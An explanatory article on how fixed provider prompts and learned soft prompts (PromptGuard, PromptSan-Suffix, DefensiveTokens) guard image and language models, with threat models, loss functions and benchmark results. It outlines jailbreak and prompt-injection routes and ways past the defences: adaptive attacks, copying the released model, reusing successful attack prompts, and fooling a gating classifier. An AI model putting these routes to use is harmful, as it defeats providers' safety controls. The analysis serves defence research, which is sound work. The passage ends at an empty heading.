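# How well fixed provider prompts protect generative models

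## What a fixed prompt prefix is and whom it has to withstand

A fixed prompt prefix is text, or a short run of learned numbers, that the provider of a generative model places before every user request. When a user types "a photo of a firefighter", the model receives the provider's prefix followed by the user's words. Providers do this to keep sexual or violent material out of the output, to make pictures of people less stereotyped, or to get better pictures. The best-known similar technique is a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model reads along with the user's message. The firefighter example comes from OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, which announced a measure for requests that describe a person without specifying race or gender. A spokesperson told New Scientist that the company modified the prompts.

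### From a request to a picture

Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $D$ numbers per embedding, the table is a $V \times D$ matrix, and the firefighter request becomes a sequence of its rows. A text encoder, a neural network already trained on language or captioned images, turns those rows into a second sequence of vectors, $c$, in which each vector also contains information about the surrounding words. Stable Diffusion, the open image model used in most of the research in this area, uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

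A diffusion model then makes the picture. In training, engineers add noise to an image and teach a network to predict that noise from the noisy image, the step number and the caption's vectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the objective for Stable Diffusion as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_t - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2$$

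where $z_t$ is a compressed version of the noisy image, $\epsilon_t$ the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. To generate, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with the same $c$ throughout. The same prompt with a different starting noise gives a different picture, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its account of the procedure.

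Stable Diffusion also exaggerates the prompt's influence. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler overshoots in the direction of the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

If the provider's words are part of $c$, this step amplifies them and the user's words alike.

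The text enters the denoising network by cross-attention. Each patch of the unfinished picture yields a query vector $q_i$, and each text token yields a key $k_j$ and a value. The network compares the patch with every key and mixes the values in proportion to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights for a patch add up to one, so a token gains weight only at the expense of other tokens, and the provider's tokens share one budget with the user's. Some newer models replace cross-attention with a joint scheme. In Qwen-Image, for example, text and image tokens have separate parameters but meet in a single attention stream, as *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. The competition for weight remains.

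### Three places for the provider's words

The model receives $[p; x]$, the provider's text $p$ followed by the user's text $x$. $p$ stays the same from one request to the next, and the user chooses $x$ freely. Some providers and researchers instead put $p$ after $x$, which gives $[x; p]$, an appended control.

In the simplest arrangement, the provider joins $p$ to a request such as "a photo of a firefighter" and passes the whole through the text encoder, so that $c = E([p; x])$. Here $p$ may be readable text. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) took plain occupation prompts such as "A nurse at work" and appended the same few instructions to each: show one person, avoid stereotypes, vary gender and ethnicity across the batch. Alternatively, $p$ may be a soft prompt, a few embedding vectors found by training, which need not match the embedding of any word. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues,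 2025) trained one for Stable Diffusion and appended it to the request. A soft prompt can reach points in the embedding space that no sentence reaches, but nobody can read it, so the provider learns what it does only by generating pictures.

Image models of this type have no separate input for the provider's text. As Yuan and colleagues point out, these models treat all text as the user's, so $p$ has no priority over $x$ and affects the image only through its vectors.

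A second arrangement replaces the CLIP-style encoder with a language model that has a system prompt. Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), built Qwen-Image this way. The system puts an instruction to describe the picture's colours, shapes, textures, spatial relations and so on before the firefighter request, and uses a different template when the user also supplies an image. It then passes the vectors from the language model's last layer to the image model; the language model writes no text at this point. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write this as $\mathbf{e} = f_\theta(u; s)$, where $u$ is the user's prompt and $s$ is the system prompt; in the notation used here these are $x$ and $p$.

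The prefix's own vectors may not reach the image model. In an experiment modelled on Qwen's recipe, the developers of *i1* (2026), an open image model, discarded them after encoding and kept only the vectors of the user's text. The prefix could still affect the image, because in a language model of this kind each token's vector depends on all the tokens before it, so "firefighter" after an instruction has a slightly different vector from "firefighter" alone. The prefix improved image quality only slightly (from 82.29 to 82.82 on one prompt-following benchmark, with the smaller of the two encoders).

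There is some reason to doubt that so faint an influence can carry a safety policy. The experiments in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) indicate that many current image models use little from the text vectors beyond the meaning of single words and their order. If so, a prefix that reaches the image model only through slight changes to the vectors of the user's tokens has limited means of affecting the picture. Results from Park and colleagues are consistent with this but don't prove it. Removing the default system prompt weakened gender associations in the text vectors but changed the pictures little. On a bias score that runs from 0 (an even spread over demographic groups) to 1 (maximal skew), Qwen-Image went from 0.902 to 0.890 and a smaller model, SANA 1.5, from 0.876 to 0.867.

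Prompt rewriting is the third option. A separate language model reads "a photo of a firefighter" and writes a new prompt, perhaps "a woman in her forties in turnout gear beside a fire engine at dusk", and the image model receives only that. The fixed part is now the rewriter's system prompt. ChatGPT rewrote requests for DALL·E 3 this way, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Microsoft rewrote every DALL·E 3 request on its Azure cloud, and customers could not switch this off, according to its *Prompt transformation* page. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists two ways to call the company's current image models, directly or through a language model. In the second case, the language model revises the prompt automatically, according to OpenAI's page on the image generation tool.

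Providers rewrite prompts to improve image quality as well as safety. A request like "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" leaves layout, style and lettering open, and diffusion models do best on dense descriptions, so *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) puts a rewriter in front of its diffusion model. The paper reports that the gain depended heavily on the rewriter's system prompt, and that a badly structured one held back a capable language model.

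Rewriting has an advantage over a fixed prefix in reducing stereotypes. With a fixed $p$ at the encoder, the same request always produces the same $c$, and only the starting noise varies. An instruction to vary gender "across the batch" is applied to each picture separately, so it doesn't assign a woman to one picture and a man to the next. A rewriter samples its words, so it can specify a different gender for each picture. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, raised the diversity of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux by rewriting prompts alone.

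### Why providers like it

A fixed prefix doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so nobody has to retrain the model or check whether retraining has damaged unrelated abilities. If a policy changes or a journalist finds an embarrassing picture the model made, an engineer can edit a sentence of the prefix and deploy it the same day. A soft prompt takes longer because it has to be trained, but the training adjusts only a few vectors.

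A fixed prompt also adds little running time. Yuan and colleagues measured 1.39 seconds per image with their soft prompt and 1.38 without it, against 6.15 for a competing method in which a fine-tuned language model rewrites the prompt. That gap probably overstates the time saved on newer systems, where generating the image takes up much more of the total. When Park and colleagues added one extra language-model call per request, the total time rose by 5% on Qwen-Image and 23% on SANA 1.5. Latency still matters to providers, and OpenAI gave it, together with complexity, as a reason for launching DALL·E 3 with a tuned system prompt and no further rewriting stage.

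Leaving the weights unchanged is also a weakness, because the model can still draw everything it could draw before. The control works only while $p$ is in the input and influences the output more than $x$ does.

### Who is on the other side

*Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual threat model for a closed commercial service. The provider has full access to the model and can add modules or safeguards. The adversary submits one variant of a prompt after another, and can also prepare attack texts on an open model at home, though that model's pictures are not good enough for the adversary's purpose. This threat model omits the ordinary customer and the outsider who plants text for somebody else's session, both of whom matter for a fixed prefix.

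| Who | Sees the prefix? | Queries the service? | Holds the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with a specific wish | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
| Evading user, hosted service | Not directly; may try to extract it | Yes, many times | No, but may hold a similar open model |
| Evading user, open model | Yes | No need | Yes |
| Third party who plants text | Usually not | From an own account, not in the victim's session | Usually not |

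The ordinary user means no harm and may want, say, the crew of a particular fire station in 1910. The prefix may override what the request plainly states, or a long, specific request may unintentionally outweigh the prefix. Peinl saw the first problem with prompt rewriting, where results for elaborate prompts sometimes departed from what the user meant. The user can't easily tell why this happens. For language models, *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer's system prompt and the deploying company's additions form layers that the end user can't see; even the companies involved often see only their own layer. Rewriting is a little more open, since both OpenAI and Microsoft return the revised prompt to the software that made the call.

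A user who evades on purpose can keep trying, using each picture or refusal to adjust the next attempt. Such a user may also try to make a language model recite its system prompt. Some providers instruct the model to decline, and Neumann and colleagues regard any answers it does give about its prompt as unreliable. Still, a provider should probably not count on secrecy, because an attacker who never learns the wording of $p$ can still search for an $x$ that defeats it.

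Someone who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show directly which change to the input moves the output in the desired direction. Researchers call this white-box access, and access through queries alone black-box access. But someone who runs an open model privately rarely needs gradients to defeat a fixed prefix, because they can leave it out. Qwen's technical report, for example, includes the model's template, and anyone who runs the model can omit it.

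The third party needs a way to get words into the model's input. With a plain encoder that receives only $x$, this happens only if the user pastes in a prompt from elsewhere. A language model that handles outside material gives the third party more ways in. For example, OpenAI's image tool accepts uploaded images and draws on the conversation so far, and Qwen-Image accepts a picture along with the request. Words hidden in such material could, in principle, put an advertisement or an insult into an honest user's firefighter picture. This is called prompt injection, while a jailbreak is a user's own attempt to obtain what the provider means to prevent.

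### Why a result for one attack need not hold for the other

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both set later text against the provider's instructions, so a defence against one may help against the other. This cannot be assumed, however, because the hostile text sits in different parts of the input. In prompt injection the input is $[p; x; d]$, where $x$ is honest and the data $d$ contains the hostile text. The defence can take $x$ as the real task and ignore any instruction in $d$, which requires only tracking where each piece of text came from. In a jailbreak the input is $[p; x]$ and $x$ itself is hostile. The model cannot ignore $x$, because its task is to respond to $x$, so the defence has to assess what the request asks for, refusing some of it and obeying the rest.

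The instruction hierarchy, a rule taught in training, ranks provider and developer instructions above the user's. It favours $p$ in an open conflict, but a jailbreak may avoid one by asking for something that $p$ does not mention or by describing a forbidden picture in innocent words. Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get. A person at the keyboard sees each result and can try again, whereas someone who plants text on a web page often never sees the output. Evidence that a prefix stops blind, one-off injections therefore does not show that it would stop a persistent user.

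### Measuring success and failure

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. It can be much lower than the share of determined attackers who eventually succeed. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

For image models, researchers more often report the unsafe ratio, the share of generated images that a safety classifier marks as unsafe. This ratio depends on the classifier. Yuan and colleagues ran two classifiers on images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The overall averages were close, at 39.21% and 38.46%, but one classifier marked 30.00% of the images from violent prompts and 36.17% of those from political prompts, while the other marked 43.67% and 21.83%. A difference of a few points between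 two defences in one category therefore means little unless both classifiers show it.

A blank image is safe but useless, so a defence also needs a measure of usefulness. The common one is the CLIP score, which measures how closely CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt align. Some papers report it as a fraction and others multiply it by 100. On the second scale, unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 26.52 on everyday captions in tests by Yuan and colleagues. The score reflects whether a firefighter appears when the prompt asks for one, but it barely reflects the firefighter's demographics. When Park and colleagues replaced Qwen-Image's default system prompt with a fixed fairness instruction, the score stayed at 0.277 while demographic bias rose slightly, from 0.859 to 0.880.

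How the attack text came about matters at least as much as the measure. A transferred attack is a text made against another model or defence and reused unchanged. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test. Let $S$ be the attacker's degree of success and $f$ the model. A transferred attack might use

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x S(f(x)), \quad \text{then test } f([p; \hat{x}]),$$

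while an adaptive attack searches with the prefix in place, for $x^* = \arg\max_x S(f([p; x]))$. Since $\hat{x}$ is one of the candidates in the second search, a perfect adaptive attacker can never do worse than a transferred one, and real attackers with enough queries usually do better. A low success rate against reused texts shows that those texts fail. It puts no ceiling on what a text written for that prefix would achieve, and reuse is common, because public collections of attack prompts are free and a fresh search against every defence is expensive.

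## Learning a safety prompt for an image model

Someone who writes a prefix by hand has to guess which words will change the pictures. With training, the provider specifies what the pictures should look like, measures the error, and uses an optimiser to adjust a few embedding vectors to reduce it. Researchers tried this on demographic stereotypes before unsafe content, and the earlier work ran into a limit of using one control for every request.

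### Balancing the people in the pictures

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *De-Stereotyping Text-to-Image Models Through Prompt Tuning*, trained a soft prompt with a "de-stereotyping loss". They report that it balances the generated images on attributes such as gender and race, and that it also works on prompts outside the training set. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, use a true prefix, a learned token placed in front of a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". The combined prompt should produce men and women about equally often.

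No single picture can be balanced, so a loss for this purpose has to score a batch. Shen and colleagues write one out for their own method. They generate $N$ images from one prompt, and a classifier $h$ gives each image $x^{(i)}$ a vector of class probabilities $p^{(i)}$, for instance the probabilities of male and female. They then draw $N$ labels $u$ at random from the distribution they want and match labels to images at the lowest total cost:

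$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_\sigma \sum_{i=1}^N \big|p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)}\big|_2$$

Averaging over many draws shows how often each image should receive each label. The most frequent label becomes the image's target $y^{(i)}$, and its frequency becomes the confidence $c^{(i)}$. The loss is the usual cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the target, restricted to images whose confidence reaches a threshold $C$:

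$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\big[c^{(i)} \ge C\big]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Suppose a batch has four pictures of firefighters, and the classifier puts the probability of "male" at 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With an even target, getting any given number of women changes the pictures least if the least clearly male ones are switched first. Across the 16 equally likely draws, the 0.6 picture is therefore labelled "female" in 15, the 0.8 picture in 11, the 0.9 picture in 5 and the 0.95 picture in 1. Training pushes the 0.6 picture firmly towards female, does the same to the 0.8 picture if the threshold is low enough, and leaves the other two male. Other loss terms keep each image close to what the unmodified model would have drawn from the same noise, and keep the faces realistic.

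Like a written instruction to "vary gender", a learned prefix gives the image model the same text vectors for every picture. But training can search for vectors that lead the model to draw a man from about half of the starting noise samples and a woman from the rest.

The search takes a lot of computation, because the optimiser has to trace the loss back from the finished picture through the denoising steps. Shen and colleagues found that the exact gradient grows out of control over these steps. When they used it to tune a soft prompt towards a single fixed image, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. With a corrected gradient, a prefix of five soft tokens greatly reduced gender bias. Hou, Li and Loy (2024) note in *AITTI* that Kim and colleagues also optimised through the sampling process, which took a lot of computation and memory.

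It is less clear whether one learned prefix works across occupations. Shen and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues trained on one occupation and tested on two others. Hou and colleagues add that Kim and colleagues themselves said the prefix transferred only to occupations with the same dominant group. A toy calculation shows why one might expect this. Suppose the prefix adds a constant to the log-odds that a picture shows a woman. If "doctor" starts at −2 (12% women) and "nurse" at +2 (88%), adding 2 brings doctors to 50% but nurses to 98%.

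Real tokens do a little better than the toy. Hou and colleagues trained one fixed gender token and tested it on ten occupations outside the training set, measuring the divergence from an even gender split, where zero is perfectly even. For five occupations that the model usually draws as women, the divergence fell by 38%, from 0.4401 to 0.2720. For five that it usually draws as men, it fell by only 20%, from 0.5166 to 0.4147. Hou and colleagues conclude that the token simply learned to produce more men, but that can't fully explain the results, since the male-dominated group also became more even. The token also changed how the model drew a "chief". When a small network computed a different token for each occupation, the divergences dropped to 0.1216 and 0.1436, though such a control is no longer fixed.

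Three of the 2023 paper's four authors later moved away from training. Their preprint, *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), lists prompt tuning among the methods that require a lot of computation and may damage the model's ordinary output. In the published version, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) steer the starting noise instead.

A correction that always goes in the same direction suits safety better than fairness. Sexually explicit requests all need to be steered away from nudity, whereas the direction of a fairness correction depends on the occupation. A safety prompt is difficult to get right because it should strongly affect some requests and barely affect the rest.

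### Training PromptGuard

PromptGuard, the soft prompt that Yuan and colleagues trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4, is the most thoroughly documented attempt. They compare it to a system prompt, but they append its vectors to the user's text. The position matters because, in CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Yuan and colleagues start with 789 malicious prompts for each of four categories: sexual, violent, political and disturbing. About a quarter come from an earlier study of unsafe image generation, another quarter come from a collection of scraped explicit material, and GPT-4o mini wrote the rest. Stable Diffusion generates images from the prompts, and the researchers discard any safe ones.

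They then make a safer version of each remaining picture with SDEdit, an editing method that partly covers an image with noise and lets a diffusion model restore it under a different prompt. For sexual pictures, the new prompt is always the same short request for a fully dressed person. For the other categories, GPT-4o writes a safe version of the original prompt. The edit changes the unsafe part and keeps the rest of the scene, so the control learns to produce a usable picture instead of the blank or blurred one it might otherwise have learned to produce. Yuan and colleagues checked all the pairs by hand. They also selected 200 harmless prompts on animals, food, people, landscapes, transport and home scenes from about 500 that GPT-4o proposed.

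For each category, Yuan and colleagues add one row to the embedding table, which grows from $V \times D$ to $(V+1) \times D$, and train only that row. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $D$ is 768, so they train 768 numbers per category and only 3,072 for all four categories in PromptGuard.

While Kim and colleagues and Shen and colleagues ran the whole sampling process during training, PromptGuard doesn't require it. The optimiser takes a stored image, adds noise, and asks the frozen network to predict that noise given the prompt with the new vector appended. For a harmless image the prediction should be correct. For a malicious prompt it should be correct on the safe twin and wrong on the unsafe original. Yuan and colleagues print the loss for malicious prompts as

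$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\lambda\Big[\sum_i \epsilon_U(z_i^{\text{org}}, i, c_m) - \sum_i \epsilon_i^{\text{org}}\Big] + (1-\lambda)\Big[\sum_i \epsilon_U(z_i^{\text{tgt}}, i, c_m) - \sum_i \epsilon_i^{\text{tgt}}\Big]$$

where $\epsilon_U$ is the network's prediction, $c_m$ contains the text vectors for the prompt plus control, and "org" and "tgt" mark the unsafe original and the safe twin. The loss for harmless prompts, $\mathcal{L}_b$, is a plain difference of the same kind.

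These equations cannot be the actual objective as printed. Each $\epsilon$ is an array of numbers, so the result is an array too, and an optimiser needs a single value to minimise. The formulas make sense if every difference stands for a squared distance, as in the standard diffusion objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_b = \sum_i \lVert \epsilon_U(z_i^{\text{ben}}, i, c_b) - \epsilon_i^{\text{ben}} \rVert_2^2$$

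$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\lambda \sum_i \lVert \epsilon_U(z_i^{\text{org}}, i, c_m) - \epsilon_i^{\text{org}} \rVert_2^2 + (1-\lambda) \sum_i \lVert \epsilon_U(z_i^{\text{tgt}}, i, c_m) - \epsilon_i^{\text{tgt}} \rVert_2^2$$

This reading fits the verbal description, in which the prediction should move closer to the safe noise and farther from the unsafe noise. But the printed equations contain no norms, so anyone repeating the work should take the exact form from the released code.

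On this reading, $\lambda$ balances repulsion from the unsafe picture against attraction to the safe one. The repulsion term has no lower limit, because prediction error can always grow, and it also carries the larger weight once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. High values would probably block more and damage more, and might make training erratic.

Yuan and colleagues train the four vectors separately and append all four to every request. They argue that a single vector for all categories would receive conflicting gradients, since images of nudity and images of political rallies have little in common. Separate vectors also let a provider add a category later without retraining the existing vectors.

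### What the control achieves on Stable Diffusion 1.4

On ordinary malicious prompts, protection lowers the average unsafe ratio from 39.21% to 5.84% as measured by the Multi-headed Safety Classifier, which Yuan and colleagues use by default. As measured by LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that judges images, the ratio falls from 38.46% to 6.18%. The closest competitor is UCE, which edits weights inside the image model to erase chosen concepts. Its averages are 12.54% with the default classifier and 14.00% with LlavaGuard. POSI, which uses a fine-tuned language model to rewrite the prompt, averages 27.88% and 22.67%.

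The averages don't show how much the four vectors add to one another's effect. The table gives the default classifier's unsafe ratios, in per cent, when Yuan and colleagues appended no vector, one vector, or all four. The settings used for the single vectors may differ from those in the full system.

| Test prompts | No control | Sexual vector | Violent vector | Political vector | Disturbing vector | All four |
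|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.17 | 12.00 | 21.50 | 41.17 | 51.83 | 1.50 |
| Violent | 30.00 | 15.00 | 22.00 | 25.33 | 22.17 | 5.17 |
| Political | 36.17 | 33.17 | 30.33 | 12.50 | 35.17 | 12.17 |
| Disturbing | 19.50 | 11.83 | 11.50 | 14.83 | 11.00 | 4.50 |

The vector trained on sexual pictures works better on violent prompts than the one trained on violent pictures. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that their violent training and test prompts don't match well. Combining the vectors brings large gains in three categories but almost none on political prompts, because only the political vector has much effect there. The combined result on those prompts, 12.17%, is practically the same as that vector's result alone.

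The political category is also odd. It covers politicians, protests and ballot boxes as well as hateful symbols and negative stereotypes, and it's hard to see what visual feature a single vector could remove from all of them. Increasing $\lambda$ helps but lowers the CLIP score on harmless captions. The political vector alone reaches 7.00% with a CLIP score of 24.31 at $\lambda = 0.4$, and 6.00% with a score of 22.29 at $\lambda = 0.7$.

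Using LlavaGuard instead of the default classifier changes several of the rankings, but the overall improvement is large enough to hold. LlavaGuard rates 7.23% of PromptGuard's political images and 11.83% of its violent ones as unsafe, which makes violence its weakest category. PromptGuard's lead on political prompts also narrows to less than a percentage point, since the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, an older method that steers the denoising away from unsafe concepts, gets 8.00%. On sexual prompts, LlavaGuard widens PromptGuard's lead over UCE. The default classifier gives 1.50% for PromptGuard and 1.83% for UCE, while LlavaGuard gives 3.83% and 11.33%.

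For harmless requests, the full control lowers the CLIP score by 0.56, from 26.52 to 25.96. Three of the alternatives score higher: SafeGen, which retrains some of the model's attention layers (26.56), Stable Diffusion's standard image filter (26.46), and Stable Diffusion 2.1, a version retrained on filtered data (26.28). Yuan and colleagues report these scores, yet they write that the drop stays within 0.5 and that their score beats those of the other protection methods. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance from a reference photograph, rises only slightly, from 0.637 to 0.646.

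The loss in CLIP score is modest, but it was measured on everyday captions, which are far from anything the control was built to suppress. Requests for a news-style picture of a protest, or a nude in the style of a museum painting, are harder cases because the control acts on every request, whatever its purpose. An average over everyday captions would not reveal damage to these requests. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a large-scale human evaluation, which they think would help most with borderline cases.

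The CLIP score also falls as more categories are covered. To test extensibility, a fifth vector was trained on self-harm, a category where unprotected Stable Diffusion has an unsafe ratio of 44.50%. The new vector alone reduces this to 23.50%, the original four reduce it to 14.50%, and all five together reduce it to 10.33%. With all five, the CLIP score falls further, to 25.68. A provider with twenty policies to enforce could not assume that the losses would stay small.

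### Sensitivity to the settings and to the model

Without retraining, PromptGuard also works on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same text encoder as version 1.4, and lowers the average unsafe ratio from 39.13% to 5.53%. Yuan and colleagues also trained new vectors for SDXL, a larger successor with a second text encoder, and for DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different encoder called T5. They tested these two models on sexual content only, so the fair comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the single vector for sexual content. The table shows the unsafe ratios for all three models in per cent.

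| $\lambda$ | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 71.17 | 51.00 | 45.00 |
| 0.1 | 38.50 | 47.00 | 41.00 |
| 0.2 | 20.00 | 44.00 | 38.00 |
| 0.3 | 18.50 | 28.00 | 25.50 |
| 0.4 | 12.00 | 23.50 | 24.00 |
| 0.5 | 30.50 | 35.50 | 21.50 |
| 0.6 | 9.00 | 34.50 | 36.50 |
| 0.7 | 3.50 | 42.50 | 39.00 |

At its best setting, the control removes about 95% of the unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only about half on SDXL and DeepFloyd. The best setting also differs between models. Yuan and colleagues recommend values between 0.6 and 0.7 based on their Stable Diffusion 1.4 results, but using 0.7 on SDXL would reduce the unsafe ratio by only 8.5 percentage points. The method has some effect on both SDXL and DeepFloyd, which they present as evidence of versatility, but an unsafe ratio above 20% would hardly satisfy a commercial service. Combining several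 vectors helped a lot on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but remains untested on the other two models. The experiments also don't include a model like Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a full language model.

The results also vary erratically with the training settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unsafe ratio rises from 12.00% to 30.50% and then falls to 9.00% as $\lambda$ increases from 0.4 to 0.6. The percentages in this test come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 images per setting and a sampling error of roughly three points, far too small to explain the jump. The ratio also fluctuates with training length, from 6.50% after 1,500 steps to 11.00% after 2,500 and 2.50% after 3,000. A learned safety prompt evidently needs testing after every training run, because a small change in the training settings can multiply the unsafe ratio several times.

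### The attack test

Yuan and colleagues also tried prompts from earlier researchers' attack methods. SneakyPrompt automatically searches for wordings that pass a service's safety filter, and they used one set of its prompts built from natural words and another from invented words. MMA-Diffusion targets filters on both text and images, and its prompts came from a public collection on nudity. The table shows the unsafe ratios, in per cent, with the plain sexual prompts from the main test for comparison.

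| Prompts | Default classifier, no control | Default classifier, PromptGuard | LlavaGuard, no control | LlavaGuard, PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 82.91 | 5.53 | 82.91 | 9.55 |
| SneakyPrompt, natural words | 52.26 | 0.00 | 53.27 | 0.50 |
| SneakyPrompt, invented words | 46.23 | 1.51 | 53.77 | 1.01 |
| Average of the attacks | 60.47 | 2.35 | 63.32 | 3.69 |
| Plain sexual prompts | 71.17 | 1.50 | 72.17 | 3.83 |

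The attack prompts aim at sexual images, so their 2.35% average is best compared with the 1.50% for plain sexual prompts. The attacks succeeded slightly more often than those plain prompts, or about equally often as measured by LlavaGuard. The 5.84% for ordinary malicious prompts is not comparable because it includes political and violent content, where PromptGuard is weaker.

MMA-Diffusion is the exception. Eleven of its prompts, out of what the percentages suggest were 199 per attack set, still produced an unsafe image. That is more than three times the rate for plain sexual prompts, and LlavaGuard also shows a clear increase. Even without any defence, the SneakyPrompt sets produced fewer unsafe images than plain prompts, presumably because rewording them to get past a filter removed some of their meaning.

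The paper describes no attack optimised with PromptGuard in place. The MMA-Diffusion prompts come from a public collection, so they are transferred attacks. Yuan and colleagues say that they reproduced SneakyPrompt, but not which system they ran it against. However, they list the resulting prompts as a dataset and report every defence on sets of the same size, which suggests that they reused one fixed list. All three sets are therefore best read as transferred attacks.

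The reused prompts are also a poor match for how PromptGuard works. SneakyPrompt searches for words that a filter will accept, but PromptGuard has no filter and never refuses a request. Its vectors steer the image towards safe content, so an attacker would search for words that steer it more strongly towards unsafe content. None of the tested prompts came from such a search.

PromptGuard was trained on natural language, and the test shows that invented words and strange phrasing do not evade it merely because they are unfamiliar. An adaptive attack would probably succeed much more often than 2.35% of the time. The control consists of four vectors, while the user can fill most of CLIP's 77-token input. Yuan and colleagues have published their code and dataset, so an attacker could train a close copy and experiment on it without querying the service. Because the control is the same for everyone,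 a prompt that defeats it once will tend to keep working, both for the person who found it and for anyone they share it with. An attacker could start with the 11 MMA-Diffusion prompts that succeeded in the test.

### Adding the control only to suspicious prompts

PromptGuard's cost to harmless users comes from being always on. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, avoid much of it with PromptSan-Suffix. This is also an appended control, but it has 20 learned vectors and goes only onto prompts that a text classifier has flagged as harmful. If $S$ is the learned suffix, $C_{\text{text}}$ the classifier's estimate of harm and $\gamma$ a threshold, the image model receives

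$$\begin{cases}[x; S] & \text{if } C_{\text{text}}(x) \ge \gamma\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system keeps different suffixes for different kinds of harm and picks one according to the category it detects.

Training starts by appending a suffix of 20 random vectors to malicious prompts and generating pictures. An image classifier scores the pictures, and the gradient of its score is used to find the ten vectors that influence the result most. The optimiser then adjusts those ten so that the text classifier rates the prompt with its suffix as safe. This cycle repeats for 15 rounds and needs no pairs of unsafe and edited images. When three, five or all 20 vectors were adjusted per round instead of ten, the finished suffix left between two and nearly four times as many detections of nudity.

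Because the image classifier only chooses which vectors to change, while the text classifier determines how they change, training could produce a suffix that misleads the text classifier without making the picture much safer. One of Xie and colleagues' experiments suggests that the suffix does mislead the classifier to some extent. They combined the suffix with a companion method that uses the same text classifier to find and alter harmful words in the prompt. When they appended the suffix first, the combination removed nudity poorly, and they suspect that the suffix had caused the classifier to misclassify the original prompt.

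Still, the suffix changes the pictures. On I2P, a public collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector found 659 exposed body parts in the output of unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 38 with PromptSan-Suffix. The best competing method left 77. These figures count body parts, including feet and armpits, so they can't be converted into an unsafe ratio.

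These figures also show why it is risky to compare defences across papers. UCE left 371 of the 659 detections in this test, a reduction of 44%. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, it cut the unsafe ratio for sexual prompts from 71.17% to 1.83%. The two teams used different prompts, detectors and UCE setups. Those choices may contribute as much to a competing defence's poor result as the defence itself does, and the same applies to the margins by which PromptGuard and PromptSan-Suffix beat their competitors.

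When PromptSan-Suffix's classifier doesn't flag a request, the user gets exactly the picture that the unprotected model would have made. The effect on ordinary users therefore depends on how often the classifier raises a false alarm. PromptGuard makes everyone's pictures slightly worse, whereas PromptSan-Suffix leaves most people's pictures unchanged and applies the full correction to a few, perhaps including the person who wants a museum-style nude.

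However, the gate gives the attacker an easier target. A prompt has to outweigh the learned vectors to defeat PromptGuard, but it can defeat PromptSan-Suffix just by looking harmless to a text classifier with about 1.1 million parameters, because the system then doesn't add the suffix. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion were designed to get past text filters, so even reused prompts from these attacks would be a more relevant test here than they were for PromptGuard. Xie and colleagues evaluate the system on I2P and everyday captions, neither of which contains prompts written to evade a classifier.

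## Learning a safety prefix for a language model, and testing it against optimised attacks

PromptGuard was tested against attack texts that earlier researchers had made for other systems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, ran a harder test on language models. They trained a soft prompt of five vectors to go in front of every input, then optimised attack texts with it in place. The method is meant to defend against prompt injection, so it assumes the user is honest.

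### Training the five tokens

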